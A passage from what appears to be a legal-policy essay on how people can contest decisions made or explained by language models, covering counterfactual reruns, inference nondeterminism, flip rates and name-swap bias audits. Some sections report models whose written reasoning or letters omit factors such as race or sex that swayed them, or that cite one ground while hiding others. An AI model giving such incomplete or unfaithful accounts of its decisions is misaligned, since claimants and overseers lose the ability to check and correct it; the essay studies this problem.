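A tribunal can already rely on evidence that a particular factor influenced a model. Suppose that correcting "nights" to "days" in Hale's file cuts denials from 70 to 20 in a hundred runs. At least 50 of the 70 denials must then have depended on the error, however chance affected the individual runs. The probability that her own denial depended on it is therefore at least 71 percent, with some allowance for the limited number of runs. That would satisfy a tribunal that asks what is more likely than not, provided the agency ran the test with the same model, prompt and settings as the original decision.

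Statistics about many people are much weaker evidence in a single case. The 3.7-point effect of religion on loans might justify an order to stop using the model, but it would not show that the model probably denied any particular applicant a loan because of his religion. To show that, he would need repeated runs of the model on his own file.

Visible reasoning is useful mainly for finding what to investigate. If Hale reads in the stored text that the employer's statement settles the question of hours, she knows which fact to correct and which run to request. She learns very little if the statement isn't mentioned. The agency should not be able to use that omission as proof that the statement was harmless, just as an employer that rejected a candidate could not rely on reasoning that never mentions race to show that race played no part. Tribunals should be even more cautious about the model's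 explanation in the letter, since it is likely to omit things that the reasoning contains.

No current method can give a tribunal a full account of why a model denied a particular claim. Rerunning the case with different facts tests only the facts someone thinks to change, and it can't show how the model interpreted "good cause" or why it gave one document more weight than another. But even if the law doesn't require a full account, an agency that defends a denial by citing the model's stated reason is making a factual assertion about what produced the decision. If that reason depends on a fact in the file, the agency can test the assertion by changing the fact and running the case again.

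## What kind of reason does a challenger need?

Hale's agency could reply that its denial letter was meant to show that the law supports the denial, not to describe what happened inside the model. On this view, Hale should answer the letter's argument and not ask where it came from. This reply relies on a distinction used in *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what a decision-maker has to keep on file. An explanation describes how a decision arose, and a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. (Justification here concerns a single decision, whereas Huang and Grote use the word for whether anyone should use the system at all.) Legal scholars disagree about whether a person is owed an explanation or a justification.

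### The case for true causes

In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri imagine a disability agency that scores claims by the words in them. Its program might deduct 50 points because a claimant can walk, but only 25 if she needs a walker and can't go further than 300 feet. Once the program has learned enough such exceptions from past cases, no official can explain why a particular claim fell short. The agency then uses a chatbot trained on old rulings to write the reasons for its decision.

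Pasquale and Malgieri call such rationales "misleading post hoc constructs", because the chatbot writes them to justify a result that the score has already determined. A claimant could rebut every sentence of the rationale without changing the score. Pasquale and Malgieri conclude that generated rationales cannot satisfy due process, which requires an agency to identify, in terms people can understand, its grounds for refusing someone.

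They also worry that an official who delegates the writing loses a check on her own judgment. A judge writing an opinion may find that the statute does not say what she remembered, and change her mind. She may miss the error if a program writes a good argument for her first impression. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, found some support for this in experiments with Chinese judges. Those who had to write their reasons before deciding were much less influenced by material meant to make them dislike the defendant. A compulsory pause had a similar effect, but delegating the writing reinforced the bias.

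In a Shenzhen court, the judge already decides first, then a language model writes reasoning for that decision, and the judge revises it. This is the order that Pasquale and Malgieri fear. Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, expected it to strengthen judges' prior beliefs, but their experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence. The danger is therefore plausible, but nobody has yet shown how large it is when a model writes the reasoning.

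Pasquale and Malgieri make one exception, which would let an agency award benefits by score without giving reasons, since nobody needs to contest an award. Of about a million US disability claims from one year, 36 percent were approved at first and 59 percent in the end, so more than 200,000 people probably waited for money they were due. Fast automatic approval would have spared many of them an appeal.

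Their argument is strongest against the arrangement they describe, in which one system decides and another explains, because the second system's explanation cannot report how the first one worked. They are less convincing in arguing that a program that predicts the next word cannot reliably identify the grounds for a decision. They were writing about much weaker chatbots, and in Arunkumar's 2026 tests, models that were given the rules named a ground that applied in 74 to 97 percent of their explanations, depending on the model.

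### The case for justifications

In science and in law, how someone reaches a conclusion is a separate matter from what supports it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, applies this distinction to credit. We do not ask a judge which neurons fired or how her mind wandered during the hearing, and a refused borrower has as little use for a model's numerical weights. Górski thinks the borrower needs the facts of her case, the relevant legal and contractual terms, and an argument that connects them. Górski's standard is demanding because a bank could not justify a refusal by citing only a score, just as a court that relies on an expert cannot simply report that the expert decided.

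Slosser and Olsen (2025) go further in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*. They argue that administrative law requires the institution's reasons, whatever moved the individual official, so a machine's reasons are acceptable if they are as good as a person's. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, to whom they are responding, hold that the law requires reasons the decision-maker "actually considered" and that we can simply ask people for theirs. Slosser and Olsen reply that people also fit explanations to their decisions afterwards.

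There is good evidence that judges' written reasons can omit what influenced their decisions. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's ruling differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that Chinese judges may also use legal techniques to rationalise a biased result.

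Much the same happened in the hiring experiment, where models' reasoning left out race and sex. But models don't necessarily share the judges' particular bias. *Judge AI* (2025) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, now an old model, and GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was.

The comparison with judges shows that stated reasons are unreliable evidence of causes in both cases, but not that causes are unimportant. Nobody can make a judge forget a case and decide it again with a different defendant, so Spamann and Klöhn had to compare groups of judges and could not say which individuals had been swayed. Hale's agency can quickly rerun her file. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that people can inspect AI systems in ways they cannot inspect brains, and describes the duty to give reasons as the law's substitute for looking inside an official's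 head. If courts accepted that substitute because they had no choice, they have less reason to accept it from an agency that can rerun the file.

Górski's point about neurons also rules out only one kind of causal explanation. "You would have got the interview if you were white" is causal too, and any applicant can understand it.

### A sound reason that hides a forbidden factor

Suppose an employer asks for three years' experience, and its model rejects a man who has two. The rejection letter cites his lack of experience, a reason that is true, lawful and relevant to the job. But the model selects women with two years' experience for interviews. Disputing the reason in the letter won't help him, because he does have only two years.

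Someone who thinks justifications are enough could answer that the employer must apply its reasons consistently, and that comparing its letters would expose the double standard. An auditor with all the letters could do this, but the applicant has only his own.

Huang and Grote discuss a similar case in which Kenji would have got a job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. A program that looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision might report only the experience. Huang and Grote argue that he can still demand a review because of the effect of race, even if race was not the main reason, provided the effect is robust. So asking an employer for its "main reason" isn't enough, since the employer can choose which of several true statements to disclose. Even an honest employer could miss the problem by checking one trait at a time. For example, a model might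 reject a woman who would have succeeded as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race.

In this case the applicant needs to know what caused the decision. Even then, he may get only a fresh decision, because the employer can still require three years if it requires them of everyone.

### A true cause that justifies nothing

Suppose Hale's agency investigates and finds that the order of the documents decided her claim. The model denies the claim when the employer's statement comes last and approves it when the statement comes first. An explanation that reported this would be faithful, but it would give no reason to deny anyone benefits, since no statute makes benefits depend on the order of documents.

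Hale could use this finding to demand a new decision, but it wouldn't help her prepare for one. She still wouldn't know whether the agency doubts that her hours changed, or accepts that they did and thinks she should have asked for another shift first. The finding also doesn't prove that she deserves the money, because an arbitrary process sometimes reaches the right result. To win the claim, she needs the agency to state its position on "good cause" in a form she can answer.

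A person needs the justification for a decision to argue that she is entitled to something, and its cause to argue that the agency decided improperly. I would not let a deployer choose which to give her, because she often can't tell which argument she has until she has seen both. An agency that writes "we denied your claim because" asserts both a justification and a cause. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) proposes giving a model credit for a plausible rationale without treating it as an account of the decision. Agencies could similarly state the legal grounds they stand behind and make only those causal claims they have tested.

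### A correct reason that doesn't help

An accurately stated, valid reason can still be useless to the person who receives it. In Arunkumar's public housing case, Gemma-4-12B's explanation mentioned the family's assets but not the home, which also disqualified the family.

Arunkumar gives an exact rule for when this happens. An explanation can help only if it cites at least one fact behind every ground that would be enough by itself to deny the request. In symbols, if *G*₁, …, *G*ₖ are the sets of facts behind the grounds and *C* is the set of facts the explanation cites, then *C* must have at least one member in common with each *G*ᵢ. Here *G*₁ contains only the assets and *G*₂ only the home. Gemma's *C* contains only the assets, so it has no member in common with *G*₂. An explanation that cited both facts would satisfy the rule.

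One reason can be enough for a challenger if the grounds for refusal overlap. In one system for controlling access to software, every ground for refusal involved the user's role, so a full explanation of any one ground also identified the fact that mattered for the others. Anyone who has the policy can check for this overlap before a model produces any output.

The study used seven rule systems, four for software permissions and three for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. Arunkumar drew 60 denials from each, half of which had several grounds, and collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models. Arunkumar gave the models the request, the decision and the policy, and the standard prompt specified two to four sentences. Another language model listed the facts cited in each explanation, and a program computed whether any change to those facts could reverse the decision.

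Benefit rules are especially prone to the problem because any one disqualifying condition is usually enough for a denial. At least two grounds applied in 70 percent of the possible denials for food assistance and about 95 percent of those for housing and student aid. These percentages count each combination of facts once, so they don't show how many real applicants fail on several grounds.

When a denial had several grounds and the explanation gave one of them in full, 37 percent of the explanations still left the applicant with no way to succeed. Stronger models and models that reasoned first did better. When reasoning was switched on or increased, the share of useful explanations from four open models rose from 40–77 percent to 89–99 percent. Denials with four or more grounds remained difficult. Three commercial models gave useful explanations for these 76 percent of the time. With more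 reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 78 percent, while GPT-6 Luna reached 88 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 93 percent.

Adding one sentence that asked for every rule behind the denial raised the share of useful explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points in all 14 open models that had started below 90 percent. The commercial models, which had little room to improve, gained at most 5 points. The explanations became longer and usually included more facts that played no part in the denial. On denials with four or more grounds, the smallest open models still gave useful explanations only 43 percent of the time. Asking three of those models what the person should change, instead of asking for every rule, did not help. A deployer whose decisions follow fixed rules can avoid many of these problems by computing the grounds and giving them to the model.

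All these percentages come from a lenient measure, which counts an explanation as useful even if the change that would work is not the one it recommends. When 13 models addressed the applicant directly and a program made exactly the changes they proposed, the request succeeded for 8 to 56 percent of explanations, depending on the model.

A reviewer who only checks whether the stated reasons are true will miss most of these failures. Arunkumar had three language models grade the explanations. When asked about correctness, the models gave high marks to 84 to 89 percent of the explanations, and did little better than chance at telling useful ones from useless ones. When asked whether acting on an explanation would get the request approved, the best of the three could tell them apart almost perfectly. An official who signs model-written letters should ask that second question. Official guidance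 can also lead to incomplete explanations. Arunkumar notes that the US credit rule, Regulation B, advises lenders that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, so a lender that follows the advice could leave out a fifth reason that still bars the loan.

### Disproving one ground is not enough

Arunkumar studied recourse, but a challenge on the facts should also have to defeat every ground for the decision. Suppose Hale produces the manager's text message and proves that she had good cause to quit. The agency may then write that claimants must be available for work and that she has said she can't work nights, which is the same fact that won her the first argument. If the first letter had listed both grounds, she could have added that she will take any day shift.

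A challenge can also succeed where recourse is impossible. In 45 to 86 percent of the possible benefit denials with several grounds, depending on the programme, no change that Arunkumar considered realistic could help, because at least one ground was a fact such as the applicant's citizenship. An applicant who cannot be expected to change her citizenship can still prove that the agency recorded it wrongly.

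A challenge to the process can succeed without showing that the outcome was wrong. The man whom the model rejected because of his sex can win without proving that he has three years' experience. A family that disproves the only ground in its letter may also win in court, if a rule like *Chenery* stops the agency from raising the home there. In both cases the decision-maker can usually decide again on the remaining ground, so it is safer to ask for every ground before appealing on one of them.

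That request is easier to satisfy when fixed rules make the decision and the model only explains it, which is the only situation Arunkumar tested. When a model decides, no program can compute a complete list of what would have led it to deny. The policy still limits the lawful grounds for denial, so Hale can ask the agency to state every ground it relies on. She should also ask it to treat that list as final, since otherwise each successful rebuttal could bring another denial letter with a new ground.

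## Would the same case get the same answer again?

Even if Hale had a complete list of the agency's grounds, she would not know whether running her file again would also have led to a denial. She can ask the agency for two kinds of rerun, which test different things.

The first is a replay of the original run, which requires the recorded settings to include the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. An output that matches the denial Hale received is good evidence that nobody altered the file afterwards, swapped in another model or edited the answer. The match is not evidence that the denial was right, because the prompt still contains her employer's false statement and the replay repeats any error it caused.

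To find out how often the model would reach the same decision, the agency has to run the case many times with new random draws. About 30 of 100 such runs on Hale's file would end in approval, while 100 exact replays, which reuse the original draws, would all end in denial.

An answer that never changes can still be wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had models make 30 judgments about contracts, twelve times each. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times on 25 of them, and four of those 25 answers were wrong.

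### How other people's requests change the answer

Random sampling is the most obvious reason for two runs to differ, but runs can differ even with the temperature set to zero, which should remove that randomness. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed this in September 2025. The company gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 word-pieces, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

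The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every word-piece, and a server handles several customers' requests together in a batch. To save time, the software divides the additions differently depending on the size of the batch. Hale's claim could therefore produce slightly different probabilities on a busy morning than at night, even though no information passes between her file and anyone else's.

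Such tiny differences matter only when two word-pieces are almost equally likely. They could hardly reverse a 70–30 split between "deny" and "approve". But a near tie can also occur earlier, while the model is writing its reasoning, and the word-piece chosen there affects everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models for this reason. Changing the number or type of chips running the model also changed the answers.

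The effect of server load on final answers can be small. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only how busy a server was, and the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5 percent) changed.

### What exact repetition costs

Thinking Machines Lab also published a remedy that makes the software add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this change, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. The change made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

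Later work has greatly reduced the slowdown caused by exact repetition. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, cut it to about 34 percent, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast methods of calculation but pads the batches to control their shape, and it processes 15 to 324 percent more text in the same time than the earlier remedy. Xin and colleagues fix only the few choices that depend on the batch. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per word-piece as normal operation, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM. An agency that runs its own model can therefore hardly argue that exact repetition is too slow.

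An agency should still test its own set-up. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a system deterministic only if the same prompt, random starting state, model and deployment always lead to exactly the same internal scores for the next word-piece, however the server schedules its work. They tested two versions of vLLM's deterministic mode and two of SGLang's. Three of the four passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma 3 4B. A mismatch in the scores doesn't necessarily change the wording, let alone the decision, but an agency whose system produces mismatches can't promise an exact replay.

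Agencies that rent a model over the internet have less control. For example, they are not meant to set the temperature for Claude Fable 5.2. In January 2026, *LLM-42* described deterministic operation as "largely confined to debugging and verification". One possible reason is that a single request that needed it could cut a whole batch's output by 56 percent.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four models on Google's cloud platform at temperature zero. The platform reported the same version of each model throughout, but the models' verdicts still varied from run to run. The experiment did not establish why, though batch effects are a likely cause. A service that keeps the version fixed may therefore still give different answers to the same case. If Hale's agency uses such a service and a replay doesn't match the record, she can't conclude that somebody tampered with the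 record, because ordinary variation could also explain the mismatch.

### When the input or the model changes

Repeating the exact prompt also doesn't show what would have happened if Hale had worded the same facts differently. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite 1,000 US consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, such as those of an older or a college-educated writer, while keeping every fact. Models then decided whether the company should do nothing, take a non-monetary step, or pay. GPT-4o-mini's decisions about payment differed between two versions of the same complaint 3.8 percent of the time, and GPT-5-mini's differed 6.3 percent of the time. At least one of the 36 versions got a different payment decision from the rest for 14.6 percent of complaints with GPT-4o-mini and 22.9 percent with GPT-5-mini.

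Some of the rewrites altered a fact. Two other models checked a sample, and one found a material change in 3.3 percent of rewrites and the other in 11.7 percent. But when Priest excluded the rewrites that either model had flagged, GPT-4o-mini's decisions were inconsistent almost as often. Every system responded at least 49 times more strongly to relevant facts than to style, so the decisions were not entirely arbitrary.

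Comparing two versions of a complaint also takes two runs, so some of the disagreement could come from ordinary variation between runs. *JudgeSense* (2026) allows for this by comparing each model's agreement across wordings with its agreement when the wording stays the same. It tested 25 models as judges on four tasks, and rewording the request reduced agreement on all four.

The order of documents can also change the answer. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés. When a model chose between two résumés, their order significantly affected its choice, so an applicant could lose an interview because her résumé came first.

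The model's input can also change when the claimant's file does not. Nevada's tool, for example, looks up relevant cases and laws, and the same search might bring up different cases next month. To replay a decision, an agency would need to have saved the text that the search returned, not just the search terms.

The model may change without notice if the deployer calls it by a general name that always points to the newest version. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used such a name and did not log which version answered in its main runs. If researchers studying model reliability can fail to record the version, an agency easily can too. Ayyagari also used general names but checked the version that the platform reported.

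Eventually the provider withdraws the model. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older Gemini Pro model, but the platform retired the older one during the study. Legal disputes can last much longer than a study, as CK's did. Once a hosted model is withdrawn, the agency can't replay Hale's denial or find out how often that model would have approved her claim. Running the claim through a newer model shows only whether a different model gives the same answer. An open-weight model avoids this problem if the agency keeps a copy, along with the software and the type of chip that ran it.

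### How often do decisions flip?

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models pick the same winner when given the same legal case repeatedly. They collected 500 US federal appeals in which the three judges had split two to one, and used a model to summarise the facts and the best arguments for each side. They then asked each of three other models who should win, 20 times per case at temperature zero. The answer changed between runs in 10.6 percent of cases for Claude 3.5, 43.0 percent for GPT-4o and 50.4 percent for Gemini 1.5.

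These figures overstate the risk in any one rerun, because one different answer out of 20 was enough to count a case as unstable. The cases were also unusually hard, and the models are now old. Still, a legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in the weight they gave to each argument. A person who receives one of these analyses cannot tell from its quality that the next run would have reached the opposite answer.

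Newer models vary widely in how often they change their verdicts. Ayyagari had models pick the better of two answers to a question, ten times for each pair of answers. On one set of questions, the flip rate was 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and up to about 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall rate was about 5 percent, but it was about 40 percent on the pairs where its verdict ever changed. Most cases always come out the same way and a few are close to a coin toss, so an average rate doesn't describe either group well.

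Whether a rerun gives the same answer seems to depend mostly on how close the case is. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2 percent of outcomes changed on an identical rerun, but the test compared answers from two models that were almost equally good. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested Jev, a specialised model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev changed its verdict in repeated passes only where its average probability was between 40 and 60 percent. Specialised models of this type can be very consistent. When *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) gave five of them the same 50 comparisons twice, four made the same choice every time and the fifth did so 96 percent of the time.

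General models are less predictable. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) tested three of them by having each grade 15 pieces of work from the Thai bar exam three times at temperature zero. Claude 4.6 Opus's grades stayed the same, but those from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro varied. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), a system that checks code for security flaws ran ten times on each of 26 prompts. When the system used Claude Opus 4.8, an average of about 83 percent of the runs for a prompt gave that prompt's most common verdict.

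Two studies tested tasks closer to decisions about people. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 students' exams four times, and 49 percent of the students got the same total all four times. In 77 percent of comparisons between two runs, a student's totals differed by no more than one point out of 40. That is good for most purposes, but one point decides whether a student at the pass mark passes. Priest gave GPT-4o-mini the same complaints again after an interval, and 97.2 percent of the new decisions matched the old ones. At that rate, a benefits agency that decided 100,000 claims twice would reach a different decision on about 2,800 of them.

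None of these studies tested benefits claims, and their rates differ too much to estimate how often Hale's case would get the same answer. To find out, she would have to ask the agency to run her file through the model repeatedly.

### What a split between runs proves

Suppose the agency does so and 30 runs in 100 approve her claim. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a result about a closely related situation, in which several equally well-supported models disagree about one person. If the decision-maker picks one of these models at random, then

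P(wrong decision) ≥ min{P(approve), P(deny)}

where P(approve) and P(deny) are the shares of such models that approve and deny. The proof is short. Imagine ten credit models, of which three approve a loan and seven refuse it. If the right decision is to approve, seven models are wrong. If it is to refuse, three are. Either way, the chance of picking a wrong one is at least 30 percent, the smaller share.

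The theorem assumes that the data about the person are accurate, that the models all come from the same selection process, and that the lender has no good reason to think its chosen model is better than the others. If the lender does have such a reason, the models' disagreement is much weaker grounds for contesting the decision. Many equally good models can also exist without disagreeing about many people. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examined predictions of reoffending and concluded that disagreement may be far less severe than a worst-case analysis suggests, because the models' predictions can overlap heavily.

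*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) extends the idea from models to prompts, since two prompts with similar overall accuracy can produce different answers to the same question. Freiesleben and colleagues do not apply the bound to repeated samples from one model and one prompt, but the arithmetic is the same. A randomly drawn run on Hale's file is therefore wrong at least 30 percent of the time.

This doesn't show which answer is right. An agency might respond by running every claim many times and adopting the majority verdict. Hale would then lose every time, and if she deserved benefits, her chance of getting the right result would fall from 30 percent to zero. Voting makes the outcome more consistent, but it makes it more accurate only if the model already tends towards the right answer.

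The argument also depends on there being one right answer. In the appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used, experienced judges disagreed, and perhaps either result was defensible. If so, a split between runs would not be evidence of error. Hale could still object that chance had decided her claim. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from the bench without needing to find that he had chosen the wrong parent.

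She should also ask for enough runs. If the model denies a file 70 percent of the time and approves it 30 percent of the time, five runs will all agree about 17 percent of the time, so five denials in a row would be weak evidence that the answer is consistent. Three approvals in ten runs are compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Thirty approvals in a hundred runs narrow the range to between 21 and 40 percent.

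### Are people more consistent?

The agency could reply that human officials would not have treated Hale any more consistently, and there is strong evidence for this. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of US asylum decisions by the legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that one judge at the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. The judges' cases may have differed somewhat, but hardly enough to explain such a gap.

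Judges can also reach different decisions from the same file. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used language models to repeat an experiment in which 61 US federal judges had to choose which state's law applied to a car accident. One state capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000 and the other had no cap, so the choice could cost the injured woman $500,000. The judges chose the legally correct state 52 percent of the time, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose it every time.

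The result is impressive, but Posner and Saran's experiment was designed to have a correct answer. In half of its versions, judges had to apply a flexible standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Posner and Saran point out that some judges who departed from the expected answer may have been using the discretion this standard allows. A "good cause" standard allows similar discretion. In a study of disability assessments, *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) found that physicians, psychologists and language models differed in how often they awarded support. The physicians and psychologists apparently understood "basic life needs" differently.

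Human inconsistency weakens the argument for returning decisions to officials just because the model's answers vary. The agency should still measure that variation, which it can do for one claimant in minutes and could never do for an official. In Miami, the outcome depended heavily on the judge, but an unlucky applicant could at least point to others who had won before a different one. Replacing fifty officials with one very steady model removes the differences between officials, but if that model reads "good cause" too narrowly, it will deny every claimant in Hale's position, and reruns will show no disagreement.

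## Can the decision be rerun with one fact changed?

If Hale's agency kept her file, it can change "nights" to "days" in the employer's statement, keep everything else the same, and run the claim again. This counterfactual run doesn't require looking inside the model, and nobody can do the same with an official who has already read the file.

The idea goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). They wanted companies to be able to explain automated decisions without describing how their software works. In their example, a bank tells a customer that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have lent to her if her income had been £45,000. They proposed giving people such statements with every automated decision, to help them understand it, contest it or get a better result next time.

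To find these statements, Wachter and colleagues had a program search for the smallest change to a person's data that would produce a chosen score. They tried it on a model that scored law students using their grades, admission test results and race. For the Black students in their examples, the smallest change that led to an average score included changing their race to white. Those students could have contested their scores on that basis without seeing the model's formula. But the results depended on how the program measured the size of a change, and with one measure they included a grade average of −1.6.

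That model always gave the same score to the same data, but a language model may not, so the agency has to find out how often the language model approves each version of the file.

### Why one rerun proves little

Suppose a job applicant suspects that a screening model held his name against him. In fact the model approves his application in 30 percent of runs, whatever name is on it. The employer changes the name and runs the application once. The chance that this run differs from the original is

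0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

so 42 percent of the time, the employer would see a change that had nothing to do with the name.

A real effect hardly stands out against this background disagreement. In *Instability Floors* (2026), Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues calculate the difference it makes. Let *p* be the approval rate with the original name and *q* the rate with the new one. Two runs with the original name disagree at a rate of 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs with the new name at a rate of 2*q*(1 − *q*). One run with each name disagree at the average of those rates plus (*q* − *p*)². If the new name doubles the approval rate from 30 to 60 percent, disagreement rises only from 42 to 54 percent. If the new name raises approvals from 70 to 90 percent, disagreement falls from 42 to 34 percent, because the model is more consistent at 90. An employer that finds no more disagreement than usual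 has therefore not shown that the name is harmless.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also measured how often a medical agent gave different answers to the same case. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times without changing anything. On average, two runs differed 8.7 percent of the time. The figure was 2.2 percent for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. If vague criteria make a model less consistent, a term like "good cause" could have the same effect.

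### A sound test

The employer should run each version many times. Say the model approves 12 of 40 runs with the applicant's own name and 24 of 40 with another. The gap is 30 percentage points, and its 95 percent confidence interval is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/40 + 0.6 × 0.4/40)

or roughly 9 to 51 points. Since the interval excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation. With the same rates but only ten runs of each version, it would stretch from −12 to 72 points and settle nothing.

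The reruns are good evidence that the name affects the applicant's chances, but weaker evidence that he lost this interview because of it. The model rejects him in 70 percent of runs under his own name and 40 percent under the other, so at least 30 of every 70 rejections, or 43 percent, depend on the name. That isn't enough to show that the name "more likely than not" changed the result. Hale's correction meets that standard because it cut denials from 70 to 20 in a hundred, a drop of 71 percent. The applicant would do better to argue that the employer gave him a worse chance because of his name.

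The employer can learn more from the same number of runs by using the same random seed for both versions in each pair. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and approves if it is below the approval rate. If the name makes no difference, two runs with the same number always agree. If the new name raises the rate from 0.3 to 0.6, the runs differ only when the number falls between those values, and the approved run is always the one with the new name. In 40 pairs, about 12 should differ. If the name had no effect on the approval rate and each differing pair were equally likely to go either way, all 12 would favour the same name only about once in 2,000 tests.

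Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used the same random draws to compare each patient with a White man who had the same medical case. This method works less well when a model writes out its reasoning, because once the two texts differ by a word, the same random numbers apply to different choices. Some services also don't accept a seed, the number that fixes the draws. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, ran GPT-5.2 without one because OpenAI's interface did not support it.

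### What counts as one fact?

Hale's file is prose, so changing one fact may take more than one edit. If her employer's statement also mentions a night-shift allowance, replacing "nights" with "days" leaves a document that contradicts itself, and the model may deny the claim because the file looks unreliable. The agency should change everything that would have been different if Hale's account were right, and nothing else. People can disagree about what that includes, so Hale and the agency should agree on the edited text before anyone sees a result.

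Race and sex are harder still to change, because a file can signal them in many ways. In 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, Tonneau and colleagues signalled whether the user was Black or White by name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. The way they signalled race mattered more than which race they signalled. The models' responses to Black and White users shifted almost identically when the kind of signal was the same, with a correlation of about 0.98, compared with about 0.66 for users of the same race with different kinds of signal. In legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users with some signals and White users with others. Swapping the name in a file therefore tests the effect of the name, which may differ from the effect of the applicant's race.

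Other clues can remain after the name is changed. Young and Matthews cite research in which nine open-weight models could still detect people's identity from the prose of résumés without names. If the applicant's file mentions a historically Black college, giving him a White-sounding name removes only some of the clues to his race, so the test may understate the effect of race.

An edit can also change the tone. Hale might replace "I worked days" with "I worked days, as my payslips prove", which adds evidence and confidence. In another study that Young and Matthews cite, a single sentence of stigmatising language pushed models towards less aggressive medical care. The agency can check whether tone affects the decision by rewording the sentence without changing the fact. Bellibatlu and colleagues designed similar controls for their audits, including a run with an irrelevant attribute. They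 also matched the word count of every description they swapped.

### What name-swap audits find

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of job applications that were identical except for a typically Black or White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Every newer model in the study either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or sex.

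Even GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in about 94 percent of pairs. It chose only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The imbalance is far too large to be chance, but because 443 pairs went the other way, a single changed answer is weak evidence of a general preference. The change could come from the associations of one particular name or from ordinary variation between runs.

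In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants scored about a twentieth of a point higher on a five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage a candidate got from being first on a list was at least as large as any racial difference they measured.

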